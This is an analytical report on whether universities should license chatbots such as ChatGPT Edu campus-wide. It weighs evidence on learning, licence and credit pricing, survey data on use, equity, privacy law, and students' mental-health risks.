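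Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than adoption. The experiment is stronger evidence that guidance helps than that adoption is useless. The first set of emails raised reported use by only 11 percentage points, so even a helpful tool would have been unlikely to change the group's average mark much. Three emails cost almost nothing, so other universities could easily repeat the second experiment.

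### When help replaces effort

Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for handing mental work to a tool. People do it whenever they write a shopping list, and it is often sensible. A student who asks a chatbot to find a definition has more attention left for the argument. Offloading does harm when students hand over the part of the task they were meant to practise.

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a widely reported study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people from Boston-area universities as they wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connections between brain regions. After the first essay, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from what they had just written, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups.

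The study is small, and only 18 people returned for a final session in which they switched between ChatGPT and no tools. People who do less of the writing would be expected to show less brain activity while they write, so the recordings don't show that ChatGPT damages the brain, although some people took them to. Participants' failure to quote from their essays is more relevant to a university, but quoting is a poor measure of whether someone understood the subject.

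Students can also let a chatbot check their work for them. Yan and colleagues describe an experiment in which undergraduates writing essays with AI relied on it instead of rereading the criteria and judging their own drafts. The researchers called this "metacognitive laziness". Students who never judge their own drafts get little practice at noticing what is wrong with them, a skill the University of Colorado's critics were right to worry about.

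The effect of a chatbot on learning seems to depend heavily on how students use it. Contractor and Reyes read the ChatGPT logs and found that 61% of the students who used it worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, while 9% had it do the work for them and 27% did both. Graders rated the essays of the students who delegated the work 1.5 SD above those of the control group. A week later, writing alone, these students scored slightly below the control group. Only about six students were in the delegating group, so the exact figures are unreliable.

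Other studies had similar results. Contractor and Reyes cite one in which people who asked for hints scored 0.29 SD higher on later problems than those who asked for answers. In another, Chinese secondary students who used AI did worse in exams, but the loss was mostly among those who finished their homework fastest. Those who spent as long on homework as students without AI did just as well. Students chose how to use the tool in both studies, so those who did better may have been more motivated.

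The time students save by using a chatbot may affect their learning as much as what they ask it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) studied millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform, before and after ChatGPT appeared. It compared problems a chatbot could do easily with problems it could not do easily, and supervised work with unsupervised work. Students spent less time on the problems and learned less from them. Nobody assigned the students to use AI, so the study relies on these comparisons to rule out other causes, but it shows what students do when they can stop early.

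Students need a reason to do the work themselves, and when only the finished essay earns marks, the chatbot weakens that reason.

### Study modes

Suppliers have responded with tutor-like modes, such as Learning mode in Claude, study mode in ChatGPT and Guided Learning in Gemini. Study mode consists mainly of extra instructions to the ordinary model. *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review by Microsoft, which itself sells a chatbot, warns that general tools without such support can harm critical thinking.

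In *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), OpenAI reports testing study mode on more than 300 college students preparing for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. In microeconomics, students offered study mode scored about 15% higher than those who studied with Google and YouTube. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and OpenAI says technical problems cut into some students' study time. The sessions were about 40 minutes long, and OpenAI accepts that the results don't show whether the gains last.

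The trial did not compare study mode with ordinary ChatGPT, the comparison a university would most want, so it can't show that study mode itself helped. OpenAI responded to the mixed results by developing new measures of motivation, persistence and memory over time. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is openly cynical about a company inventing a new measure to show that its product works. Long-term measures are a good idea, but someone other than the seller should apply them.

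Guided Learning has stronger evidence from schools. A trial in Sierra Leone randomly assigned 48 mathematics classrooms either to use it in half their weekly lessons for eight weeks or to continue as normal. Contractor and Reyes report a gain of 0.26 standard deviations on a test taken without AI. The pupils were in grades 7 and 8 and used it during lessons, so the trial is weaker evidence about undergraduates studying alone.

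Students can easily avoid study mode. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* promoted the option to turn it on and off during a conversation as a benefit. A university could ask its supplier to lock the setting, but students could still open another chatbot. The students most likely to have a chatbot do their work are also the least likely to choose a mode that refuses to do it.

Pupils may make little use of an AI tutor even when it is hard to get answers from it. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The researchers set it to coach pupils instead of giving answers. Scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and pupils rarely used the tutor in earnest.

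A more hopeful possibility is that study modes teach habits that students keep when they use ordinary chatbots. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement* (2026), graduate students learning to program worked with either a tutor that asked questions or one that helped them improve their prompts. The two groups behaved much the same at first. Later, when everyone used an ordinary chatbot, the students who had worked with the questioning tutor engaged more in understanding the material. The sample was small, so the finding needs a larger trial.

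### Grades across a whole university

There seems to be no published study of whether a campus-wide chatbot licence changes students' grades or keeps more of them enrolled, even though many universities have bought one. The closest evidence comes from studies of grades after ChatGPT became available to everybody.

In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 138,386 students at an American university from 2016 to 2025. They reasoned that if students were handing work to AI, grades should have risen faster in courses that relied on take-home essays and problem sets than in courses with supervised exams. They found no reliable difference, and their data rule out an average effect larger than 0.11 points on a four-point scale.

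Studies at an Israeli university and a public university in Texas found that grades rose in courses exposed to chatbots. The Israeli increase was only about 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100. Even a large rise would be hard to interpret, because grades for take-home work partly measure how well students perform with help. Lecturers had also been moving back towards supervised assessment since the pandemic, which may have kept grades down.

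There is less evidence on whether chatbots affect dropout. *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026) found that course withdrawals fell from 4.95% to 4.17% after ChatGPT's release, and failures fell from 3.96% to 2.57%. The study had no comparison group, so the changes could have many causes, including recovery from the pandemic. Withdrawing from a course is also different from dropping out of university.

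Li and colleagues cite a trial that offered a chatbot to students in a very large online coding class. The offer reduced engagement, though it may have raised exam results among those who took it up. If a campus licence had the same effects, an average across all students might not show either one. A university could check for them by giving accounts to departments in random order and comparing results on supervised exams.

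### Old models and new ones

Many of these findings are based on models that suppliers have since replaced several times. The Turkish and Harvard trials used GPT-4, and the Middlebury and business-advice trials used GPT-4o. Current chatbots are far more accurate and can complete much longer assignments. GPT-4 solved only about half of the Turkish practice problems correctly, while today's models would solve them almost without error.

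Better models should give better explanations and mislead fewer beginners. Some of the instructors in the trial by Li and colleagues struggled to get their tools to work as intended, and one gave up because the answers weren't accurate enough. Such problems should become rarer, but a more reliable model is also more tempting to copy from. A university therefore can't tell from the old trials whether a current chatbot would help more or harm more. The trials' findings about effort probably remain useful, because students still have deadlines and want to finish early.

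### A general chatbot, a course tutor or no provision

Evidence on learning gives a university little reason to buy a general chatbot for everyone, or to fear that buying one would do great damage. Trials compare students who have AI with students who don't, but on most campuses nearly everyone already has it. A licence would change which version people use, their usage limits and perhaps how often they use it, so its effect on learning is probably smaller than the effects in the trials. A university that buys one anyway could show students how to use it for practice and explanation. The Chilean result suggests this can work, but the Nottingham result is a reason to test the advice first.

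The case for chatbot tutors that lecturers design for their own courses is stronger, at least in quantitative subjects with supervised exams. There is far less evidence for history or literature, where students learn more through writing. A course tutor doesn't require a campus licence. Gallegos built one that students could open through the free version of ChatGPT, though data rules like Colorado's would make this harder. Lecturers need time to write instructions, test the tutor's answers and revise it when it reveals too much of the solution, so a university that pays only for accounts will probably get few good tutors.

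A university that provides no chatbot doesn't protect its students from offloading, since they can open free chatbots that resemble the plain ones that did harm in Turkey. But it isn't denying them a proven benefit either, unless its lecturers would have used the tools to build good tutors. Critics had asked for trials with unaided exams. The work of Li and colleagues now provides one, and its results favour carefully designed AI. It doesn't show that students keep the gains after the course ends, and few of the classes had used their tools for a second or third term.

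## Is a campus licence worth its price?

If a licence does little for learning, the case for it depends on its cost, how much it is used and whether it reaches students who would otherwise go without. The prices several American universities pay are public and look low per person, but under the newest contracts universities often pay extra for the more powerful models, so the headline price may not reflect the final bill.

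### What universities pay per person

CSU has the longest record of prices. LAist's *Inside Cal State's big $17 million bet on ChatGPT for all* used public records to show that CSU paid about $1.9 million for 40,000 users in the first half of 2025, then $15 million for 500,000 users in the year to June 2026. The price per user fell from about $95 a year to $30.

The renewal costs $13 million a year for three years and covers more than 470,000 students and 63,000 employees, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California State University renews controversial system-wide contract with OpenAI*. That comes to about $24 per person a year. California State University (CSU) quotes $1.60 per user without giving the period. This must be a monthly figure, because $13 million divided among 675,000 users is about $19 each a year, or $1.60 a month. But 675,000 is the number of users CSU expects to reach, including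 recent graduates and, according to San José State University, employees of campus auxiliaries, which are separate bodies that run services for the campuses.

At the nearest rival's price of $8 per person a month, licences for the same 675,000 people would have cost about $65 million a year. CSU doesn't name the bidder or describe the offer, and the higher bid may have included more.

Axios' *CU signs $2M OpenAI deal for ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that the University of Colorado is paying $20 a place. The system office pays in the first year and the four campuses pay after that. USC didn't tell its student newspaper what it was paying, but the Los Angeles Times' *A $17-million bet brought ChatGPT to CSU campuses* put the price at $3.1 million a year for 80,000 people.

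UC pays by far the least per person. Its $1.2 million gives all students and faculty "full access to ChatGPT Edu" (Melhado, 2026, *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT*). UC has more than 300,000 students and 265,000 faculty and staff (Faisal, 2026, *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex*), so the price is about $2 each. The contract excludes UC's hospitals and clinics, so the true figure is somewhat higher if the 265,000 includes people who work there. Even counting only students, it would be $4.

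| Contract | Fee per year | People covered | Price per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSU, July 2025 to June 2026 | $15 million | 500,000 | $30 |
| CSU, from July 2026 | $13 million | about 533,000 | $24 |
| Colorado, from 2026 | $2 million | up to 100,000 | $20 |
| USC, from 2026 | $3.1 million | 80,000 | $39 |
| UC, from December 2026 | $1.2 million | about 565,000 | $2 |

However, UC's fee for "full access" covers only the basic models. Anyone who wants the advanced ones must pay for credits, the units in which OpenAI charges for heavier use. UC gets a 20% discount on credits, and OpenAI waives its usual $10 monthly charge per user for the programming tool Codex. So UC is buying less than CSU bought in 2025, and the two prices aren't really comparable.

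### What each actual user costs

Dividing a campus licence's fee by the number of people eligible to use it understates the cost per user, because many never log in. People across CSU had activated more than 140,000 accounts by September 2025, according to *Chatting it up with high priced bots*, an article in Chico State's student newspaper, The Orion. That was 28% of the accounts CSU had bought for the year, so each activated account cost about $107. Usage was similarly low in CSU's own survey that autumn, with only about a fifth of the students who replied using the official version of ChatGPT.

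Both counts are more than a year old, and take-up has probably risen. But not every activated account is used regularly. Landon Block, a political science student at Cal Poly San Luis Obispo, told the Los Angeles Times of using the university's ChatGPT just once.

A university could instead buy accounts only for people who ask. UC Davis was doing this for its faculty and staff before the system-wide deal, at $144 a year each. At that price, CSU's $13 million would buy about 90,000 accounts, enough for 17% of its students and employees. The licence for everyone is therefore cheaper if more than 17% would otherwise ask for an account. The break-even share is 14% at Colorado, 27% at USC and less than 2% at UC.

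By the 2025 count, CSU has just enough accounts for its campus licence to cost less than individual ones. But some people who opened an account out of curiosity wouldn't have applied for one, and most could have kept using the free version. If only half of CSU's 140,000 accounts were in regular use, that would be 13% of the people eligible, and individual accounts would have cost less. The UC Davis accounts also came with 100 credits a week, which a campus licence may not match.

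Pricing helps explain why a university that wants a chatbot for its staff also buys one for its students. Accounts for all 63,000 CSU employees at UC Davis's price would cost about $9 million a year. For another $4 million, CSU also covers 470,000 students. Saving an employee a few hours a year would be enough to justify $107, though CSU doesn't seem to have published any measurement of time saved.

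CSU hired a firm to assess the return on its first contract, looking at classroom use, learning, administrative productivity and environmental impact, LAist reported. CSU doesn't refer to the firm's findings in any of the five priorities it lists for the renewal. Price is one of those priorities, but a price that is a fifth of a rival's shows only that CSU chose the cheaper supplier, not that renewing was better than having no contract.

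### From flat fees to usage billing

Flat fees are a good deal for heavy users. At UCOP, UC's head office, 773 licensed users sent an average of about 690 messages between April 2025 and April 2026, or 13 a week. Nine of them sent more than 5,000. Under a flat fee, the supplier bears the extra cost of those nine, whereas under usage billing the university does.

In *Upcoming Changes to ChatGPT Edu Subscriptions*, the University of Connecticut's IT department warned faculty and staff that OpenAI's pricing would change on 1 July 2026. Until then, a set price had covered both basic and advanced models. Under the new "subscription-plus-usage" pricing, the subscription would cover basic models and a few advanced features, and people would pay for each use of the rest. When UConn announced that it would charge for usage, it was still asking OpenAI how to view usage data.

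The university then offered two tiers, described in UConn's *ChatGPT Edu Renewals and Pricing*. The Base tier costs $236 a year, the same as before, and includes 60 credits a week. Users who run out must wait until the next week or go back to the basic models. The Power tier starts at the same price but lets a user spend up to 10,000 more credits a week. A credit costs about four cents, so one person could add $400 a week to a department's bill, or nearly $21,000 a year.

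More powerful models use up credits quickly. The University of Maryland's *UMD ChatGPT Edu Billing & Usage Guide* lists 10 credits for a message to a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, 30 for a message to an agent and 50 for a message to the stronger Pro version of the reasoning model. Universities' allowances differ widely. According to University of Illinois guidance, its base licence needs a separate credit package before anyone can use reasoning models. The University of Maine System's *What is ChatGPT Edu* lists different amounts for students, staff and faculty. The last column of this table applies Maryland's rate to all of them.

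| Licence | Credits included | Reasoning messages per month |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland, Standard ($30 a month) | 500 a month | 50 |
| UC Davis, before the UC-wide deal | 100 a week | about 43 |
| Maine, faculty | 350 a month | 35 |
| UConn, Base | 60 a week | 26 |
| Maine, staff | 225 a month | about 22 |
| Maine, students | 50 a month | 5 |
| Illinois, base | none | 0 |

A student might need more than five reasoning messages for one problem sheet. In Maryland's guide, an example afternoon of four reasoning messages, two extra images and one extra research report uses 100 credits, twice what a Maine student gets for a month. But all these universities include the basic models without a message charge, and those are enough for many essays and revision questions.

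A finance office can budget for a fixed allowance, but spending above it is much harder to predict. Codex has no set price per request, because OpenAI charges for the amount of text the program reads and writes. In another of Maryland's examples, a run that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 5,000 costs about 7 credits, or 29 cents at Connecticut's rate. A student who started twenty such runs every weekday would spend $29 a week, which is more than Colorado pays for a student's place for a year. An agent may also go through many rounds of reading and writing before it finishes a task, so the person who starts it can't know the cost in advance.

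People can also use credits without meaning to. Taylor (2026), in a guide for the University of Colorado's Colorado Springs campus, explains that ChatGPT's default setting may send a hard question to a reasoning model, which uses credits. Until April 2026, custom GPTs that ran on the older GPT-4o also used credits, so a lecturer who had built a course assistant on that model could have been using up students' allowances.

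Prices may also change during a budget year. The University of Alabama at Birmingham charges faculty and staff $108 a month for Codex and warns that the cost may change after six months. Spending can exceed a set budget too. For software that connects directly to OpenAI's models, the University of California Office of the President tells project teams that the budget they set "is not a hard cap" and that they must watch their own spending.

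CSU's first contract with OpenAI, signed in January 2025, also based any usage charge on the company's own calculation of usage. It promised that CSU's features would never permanently fall below those of other ChatGPT Edu customers, but that is little protection if OpenAI starts charging every Edu customer credits for a feature. CSU could cancel and recover the unused part of its fee if an update materially reduced the service. But cancelling would have forced hundreds of thousands of people to change tools in the middle of a term, which is the kind of lock-in that supporters of gateways warn about.

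UC's price of $2 per person looks less remarkable once credits are included. If UC gave its 300,000 students the 50 credits a month that Maine gives, the credits would cost up to $5.8 million a year at Connecticut's price, less UC's 20% discount. That is nearly five times the whole contract fee, and it would bring UC's cost per student to about $21, close to what CSU and Colorado pay. UC could avoid this cost by leaving departments or individuals to buy credits, but then the students with the least money would get only the basic models.

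### California State University's survey

Researchers at San Diego State University ran the survey in autumn 2025 and invited more than 470,000 students and 61,000 employees, according to eCampus News' *Dissecting higher ed’s complex–yet promising–relationship with AI*. About 18% replied, or 94,000 people: just over 80,000 students, more than 6,000 faculty and more than 7,300 other staff. Enthusiasts and opponents were probably more likely to answer than people who rarely think about AI, so the percentages may not represent CSU as a whole.

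The well-known finding that 95% had used an AI tool is a weak measure of adoption, because the 21 tools listed included popular ones such as Canva, for design, and Grammarly, for checking writing. Regular use is a better measure, and just over half of students reported it. Campus Technology's *CSU Shares AI Learnings in Systemwide Survey* reports that about 30% of students use ChatGPT every day. According to the Los Angeles Times, that figure covers only students who named ChatGPT as their top tool, so the share among all students is probably lower.

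Faculty gave the most divided answers, with 56% reporting a positive effect on their teaching and research and 52% a negative one, so at least some reported both. A lecturer might find AI useful for preparing slides, for example, but have to redesign essay questions because students use it too. In the same survey, 55% of faculty said they used AI to develop course materials. More than 70% of other staff reported a positive effect on their work, so they have the clearest case for an account.

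Only about half of students wanted formal training in AI, compared with seven in ten faculty and more than eight in ten other staff. Few had taken the training CSU offered. Ground News' *Cal State Struck a Surprise Deal with OpenAI*, a summary of press coverage, gives completion rates of 0.7% for students, which would be about 3,300 of the system's 470,000, and 16% for faculty. The faculty rate is consistent with CSU's own count of more than 4,300 trained faculty. Colorado avoids low uptake by making its training compulsory, although a half-hour course may teach people little.

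CSU also spent $3 million on grants for 63 teaching projects, compared with $15 million for one year's licence. If training and course design help students more than accounts do, as the trials in the last section suggest, CSU seems to have spent too much on the licence relative to the grants.

The survey covered people's awareness and use of AI, their attitudes, their training and their expectations. Because people were reporting their own impressions, their answers could not show whether students learned more, staff saved time or the licence was worth its price. There was also no comparable system-wide survey from before the licence, though San Diego State has surveyed its own campus since 2023 and may have a baseline for that one university.

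The researchers repeated the system-wide survey in 2026. EDUCAUSE's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026), a listing for a conference session on 30 September, advertised a preview of the findings, but the full results don't seem to be public yet. The most useful figure would be the share of students who use the official ChatGPT. If it is still around a fifth after two years, CSU will find it hard to argue that its students wanted the licence.

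### Whether a licence narrows the gaps between students

CSU, Colorado and UC all defend their licences on grounds of fairness. At CSU the clearest gap was between campuses. CSU's Ed Clark told LAist that those with more resources were already signing their own deals with suppliers, which left students at the others without access. A system-wide licence closes that gap as soon as it starts, because everyone gets the same product.

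The evidence about individual students is thinner. James Frazee, San Diego State's chief information officer, said the university could see who had used a university email address to sign up for free or paid versions of ChatGPT, and described a "dramatic difference" between the haves and have-nots. The Orion quotes no numbers. San Diego State tells people not to sign up with their university addresses, so the records cover only those who ignored the advice. The records show that some people paid and others didn't, but not that those who didn't were poorer.

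British data on household background are more precise but show a modest gap of eight percentage points in HEPI's figures on generating text. Gender seems to matter as well. Frazee said CSU data showed that male students were "dramatically more comfortable" with AI than female students. Subject of study matters too, since arts and humanities students in HEPI's survey were much less likely than average to expect AI-generated work to earn a good grade. A free account may help a student who couldn't afford one, but it does little for someone who is uneasy with the tool or sees no use for it.

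In CSU's survey, 53% of students who were the first in their family to go to university wanted formal training, compared with 45% of the rest. The gap is small, but it is in the direction a university would hope for, and paid time for training might reach these students better than another software account.

Price also matters less while suppliers are giving their products away. An American student at a university without a licence can use Google's free year, for example, although students short of money have good reason to avoid anything that renews automatically. A university would still be unwise to sign a three-year contract on the assumption that poorer students have no other access to a chatbot.

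Usage billing creates a new inequality among people covered by the same licence. Maine gives faculty seven times as many credits as students, and only departments can buy the larger allowances. A student who needs more must pay for a personal account, so those who can afford one will get more use. A normal licence such as Maine's, which allows five reasoning messages a month, also falls far short of the unrestricted use that Carrigan thinks equal access would require.

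Nobody seems to have published a study of whether a campus licence narrows the differences in chatbot use by income, subject or gender. Universities could find out fairly cheaply. CU Boulder, for example, could remove the names from data it already collects and compare use among students who do and don't receive financial aid. Colorado's contract is renewable annually, and its campuses take over the bill in the second year, which would be a natural time for each to check. If students on financial aid used ChatGPT Edu less than their classmates, more of the money would be going to people who could have paid for it themselves.

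## Is an official chatbot safer than a personal account?

California State University put data privacy first among its criteria for renewing its contract with OpenAI, ahead of price. An official account protects university records better than a personal one. But it may have fewer safeguards for students in distress, and the case that it is safer is also weaker when the chatbot can act inside someone's email.

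### Consumer terms and campus terms

When someone signs in to a ChatGPT account that a university manages, the university's contract applies instead of OpenAI's consumer terms, according to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*. The table combines that page with OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

| | Personal account (Free, Plus or Pro) | ChatGPT Edu account |
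|---|---|---|
| Training OpenAI's models | Allowed unless the user opts out | Off by default, though the university can opt in |
| Chats the user keeps | Stay until the user deletes them | Stay for as long as the university's settings allow |
| Chats the user deletes | Gone within 30 days, barring legal or security reasons | Gone within 30 days, barring legal reasons |
| University's access to chats | None | Administrators may be able to read, export and delete them |
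| 2025 court order to keep deleted chats | Applied | Did not apply |

Universities can negotiate stricter terms. The University of Colorado's contract prohibits OpenAI from training its models on the university's data, according to the Colorado Springs campus's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. CSU's *ChatGPT Edu FAQ* describes a similar clause.

The court order in the last row is the best evidence that a campus contract protects people. The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI over copyright wanted the company to keep chats that might help their case. In *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, magistrate judge Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI on 13 May to preserve all the output it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. For more than four months, people who deleted a chat from a personal account could not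 be sure it was gone. The order stopped applying to new chats on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still holds some from the preceding months. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) notes an exception for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

A university may still have to disclose chats from a campus account. Colorado says it may have to do so in response to court orders, investigations of possible policy violations or requests under the state's open-records act. A lecturer's chats about university business may therefore be public records, although the act exempts student records.

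Official chats are also less private than universities make them sound. Mashable's *ChatGPT on campus* (2025) reported official statements that neither OpenAI nor university administrators could see a student's chat history. But CSU's Ed Clark told the same reporter that the university could request it in a legal matter, and OpenAI tells users that administrators may be able to export their prompts, uploaded files and replies. CSU and Colorado promise not to monitor individual conversations, but new management could change that policy.

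Old chats can also come under a university's control unexpectedly. If a university claims its email domain, OpenAI may turn accounts opened with its addresses into managed ones. Colorado lets people merge such an account into the official one, with or without deleting its history first, or move it to a private address. This choice matters to students whose old chats cover more than coursework.

Students probably won't choose the official account for privacy alone. In the survey by Stephenson and Armstrong, 18% of UK undergraduates said that poor protection of their data made them less likely to use AI, down from 23% a year earlier.

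### What staff may type into it

Universities classify data by sensitivity to decide what each tool may receive. The four protection levels that limit UC San Diego's gateway apply across the University of California, and UCOP's *Classification of Information and IT Resources* defines them by the harm that disclosure could do. The examples in this table come from UCOP's *UC Protection Level Classification Guide* (2017), and the last column gives the rule for UCOP's own ChatGPT Edu accounts, as UCOP explains it to staff.

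| Level | Possible harm | Examples | ChatGPT Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Minimal, because the information is public | Course catalogues, press releases | Allowed |
| P2 | Minor damage or small losses | Exam questions, routine emails, unpublished drafts | Allowed |
| P3 | Moderate damage, small to moderate fines | Student education records, personnel files | Allowed |
| P4 | Large fines, legal violations or serious harm to people | Medical records, Social Security numbers, disability information | Only with a manager's approval and a formal request |

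Whether staff may enter data into an official chatbot depends on the product as well as the data's sensitivity. In May 2025, UCOP (2025) allowed staff to put P3 data into ChatGPT Edu but only P1 and P2 data into Microsoft Copilot Chat, the basic version included with their accounts. UCLA has approved Anthropic's tools only up to P2. Staff with several official chatbots may have to remember a different limit for each, and the easiest one to open may have the lowest limit.

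The extra step for P4 data is an email exchange in which the manager must "reply all" so that the privacy office can track the request. This step works only if people recognise P4 data before they paste it. The right level isn't always obvious, and UC itself moved exams from P3 to P2 in 2019. According to the guide, too high a level adds cost and too low a level can lead to a breach.

### What FERPA and the GDPR require

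The main American law on student privacy is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA). It covers records about students kept by a university or someone acting for it. A university generally needs a student's consent before it discloses identifiable information from these records. One exception lets it share them with a contractor that does work its own staff would otherwise do, as long as the university directly controls how the contractor uses them. A campus licence can meet that condition, but a lecturer's personal account can't, because the university doesn't control it. The ultimate penalty is the loss of federal funding, and students can't sue under the act.

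The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, whether or not it is in an official record. It binds organisations anywhere in the world if they target people in the EU or collect data about them, and the UK has kept a very similar law. A university must have a lawful reason for each use of personal data, use no more than it needs, and tell people what it is doing. If a supplier processes the data for the university, their contract must limit the supplier to the university's instructions. Sending data outside Europe requires further safeguards. Regulators can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can claim compensation.

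A licence therefore solves more of the legal problem in the United States than in Europe. In both places it provides the contract that a personal account lacks, but a European university must also be able to explain why the chatbot needed the student's data.

### A lecturer with thirty essays

Suppose a lecturer pastes thirty student essays, with names at the top, into a personal ChatGPT account to get draft comments. OpenAI may train its models on the essays unless the lecturer has opted out, and they stay in the account until the lecturer deletes them. If a student asks the university what happened to the work, nobody there can check or delete it. In the United States the university has probably disclosed student records without consent. In Europe it has no contract with OpenAI covering the data. Removing the names would help a lot, but an essay about growing up in a particular village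 may still identify its author. At Colorado the lecturer has also broken the ban on personal accounts, even if no harm follows.

If the lecturer does the same thing in the official account, the contract covers the essays, OpenAI doesn't train on them, and the university can find and delete them. Student education records are classified as P3, which is within the head office's limit for ChatGPT Edu.

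Even so, a lecturer at UCLA would have to check first, because UCLA DTS, the campus's technology department, bars people from entering coursework or grades into AI tools unless UCLA has explicitly approved it in a secure environment. If a student has attached a disability letter to explain a late essay, that letter is probably P4. The lecturer could also leak the essays by loading them into a custom GPT and sharing it. Colorado warns that people can share content with anyone in the same workspace.

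The official account is clearly the better place for the essays. It is much safer than careless use of a personal account, but the gain is smaller if the lecturer already removes the names and opts out of training. Students may reasonably object to either account because they wrote for a person.

### Students who confide in chatbots

The university's control over an official chatbot account protects student records, but it may also make students reluctant to use the account to discuss private matters such as a breakdown or a drug problem.

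Such conversations are fairly common. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 15% of UK undergraduates had used AI that academic year for friendship, company, advice or tackling loneliness, and 8% had used counselling or therapy provided solely by AI. The first figure probably includes some students who wanted practical advice, such as how to deal with a landlord. Asked how AI affected their loneliness, 21% of students said they felt less lonely, 20% felt more lonely and 59% noticed no effect. Students who were often lonely were no more likely than others to report an effect.

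The cases that matter most are rare and serious, such as conversations about suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the 140,000 accounts activated at CSU by September 2025 were all in weekly use, about 210 people a week would have such conversations at that rate. Students may differ from other users, and some would use a personal account for these conversations, but a large university should expect some of them on the service it pays for.

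OpenAI says it worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's replies and cut the number that fell short of its standard by 65–80%. The company set that standard and measured the results itself, and by its own figures 20–35% of the inadequate replies remained. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions on suicide or self-harm and to show local crisis resources instead.

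Several families have sued chatbot suppliers. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 and had started using ChatGPT for homework, allege that it validated his suicidal thinking before he died in April 2025. In May 2026, the family of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student at UC Merced, sued OpenAI over his fatal overdose (ABA Journal, *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death*). The complaint alleges that ChatGPT "actively recommended" a dangerous combination of substances (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). These are allegations, and both suits are against OpenAI, not a university.

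An official account gives students little extra protection from this kind of harm. OpenAI told Mashable that ChatGPT Edu has the same default guardrails as the public version, and it may lack one safeguard that personal accounts have. In May 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, which lets an adult name someone to alert if a trained reviewer concludes that the user is at acute risk. The alert contains no chat transcript. heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* reported that the feature works only in personal accounts, and C# Corner's *OpenAI Launches “Trusted Contact” in ChatGPT* listed Edu workspaces among those without it at launch. A student who switches to the official account on the university's advice could therefore lose this safeguard. Universities could ask OpenAI to extend it to Edu accounts, and a campus counselling service might be a sensible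 contact for students who have nobody else to name.

CSU responded to the Raine case by telling students not to rely on ChatGPT for professional advice, especially about mental health, and directing them to campus services and the 988 crisis line. San Diego State made training on AI and mental health compulsory. Clark said CSU had also suggested automatic pop-ups for users who repeatedly show troubling behaviour, and that OpenAI had agreed to look into it. But OpenAI's sample prompts for college students included journaling prompts for managing anxiety, which makes CSU's warning harder to take seriously.

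Academics have asked for more than warnings. McMinn and McIntosh (2025), in *While we worry about plagiarism, AI coaches suicide. Here’s how to respond*, want universities to teach students how to cope with a chatbot's psychological effects as well as how to use it. Times Higher Education's *Universities must respond to students’ emotional reliance on AI* calls this "relational literacy" and argues that universities should also stop handing care over to systems that can't provide it safely. Meeting the second demand would cost more, but it would probably be more useful to a student on a long waiting list for counselling.

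### What duty a university takes on

No court seems to have ruled on whether a university is liable for harm from a chatbot it supplied. The law firm Browne Jacobson explains that universities in England have a duty not to harm students by their own actions, but usually have none for failing to act unless they have assumed responsibility for the student. In the case of Natasha Abrahart, a University of Bristol student who took her own life, the High Court upheld a ruling that the university had breached the Equality Act 2010 but declined to decide whether it owed her a duty of care in negligence (New Law Journal, 2024). MPs were still debating a statutory duty in January 2026, when one said that workplaces, prisons and hospitals have duties of care while universities have none towards their students (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 13th January 2026*, 2026).

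Because supplying a chatbot is an act rather than an omission, a claimant could argue that the narrower English duty already covers it. The claimant would still have to show that the harm was foreseeable and that the official chatbot caused it, which is difficult when the student could have had the same conversation on a free account.

California's law is more favourable to students. Wonkhe recounts how a UCLA student attacked a fellow student, Katherine, after staff had discussed the risk he posed. She argued that enrolment created a special relationship with the university, and in 2018 the state's Supreme Court agreed that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in the classroom. Extending that duty to a chatbot that a student uses on their phone at night would be a big step.

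Laura Arango, a lawyer with experience of product liability cases, told Mashable that liability would depend on the circumstances. A court might consider whether the university paid for the best version, added safety restrictions, trained students and warned them of the risks. Promoting the chatbot for wellbeing might increase the university's liability. It would cost universities little to keep wellbeing out of their promotional material and put the warning where students sign in.

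CSU academics disagree about what supplying ChatGPT implies. Martha Lincoln, who co-wrote the petition against the contract, told Local News Matters (2026) that by supplying it, CSU tells students it is "fine and safe to use". Taiyo Inoue, a mathematician at Cal Poly Maritime Academy, replied that concerns about mental health are the reason universities should be involved. Lincoln has the stronger argument as long as the official version has no more safeguards than the public one. Inoue's case would be stronger if CSU got the pop-ups it asked for.

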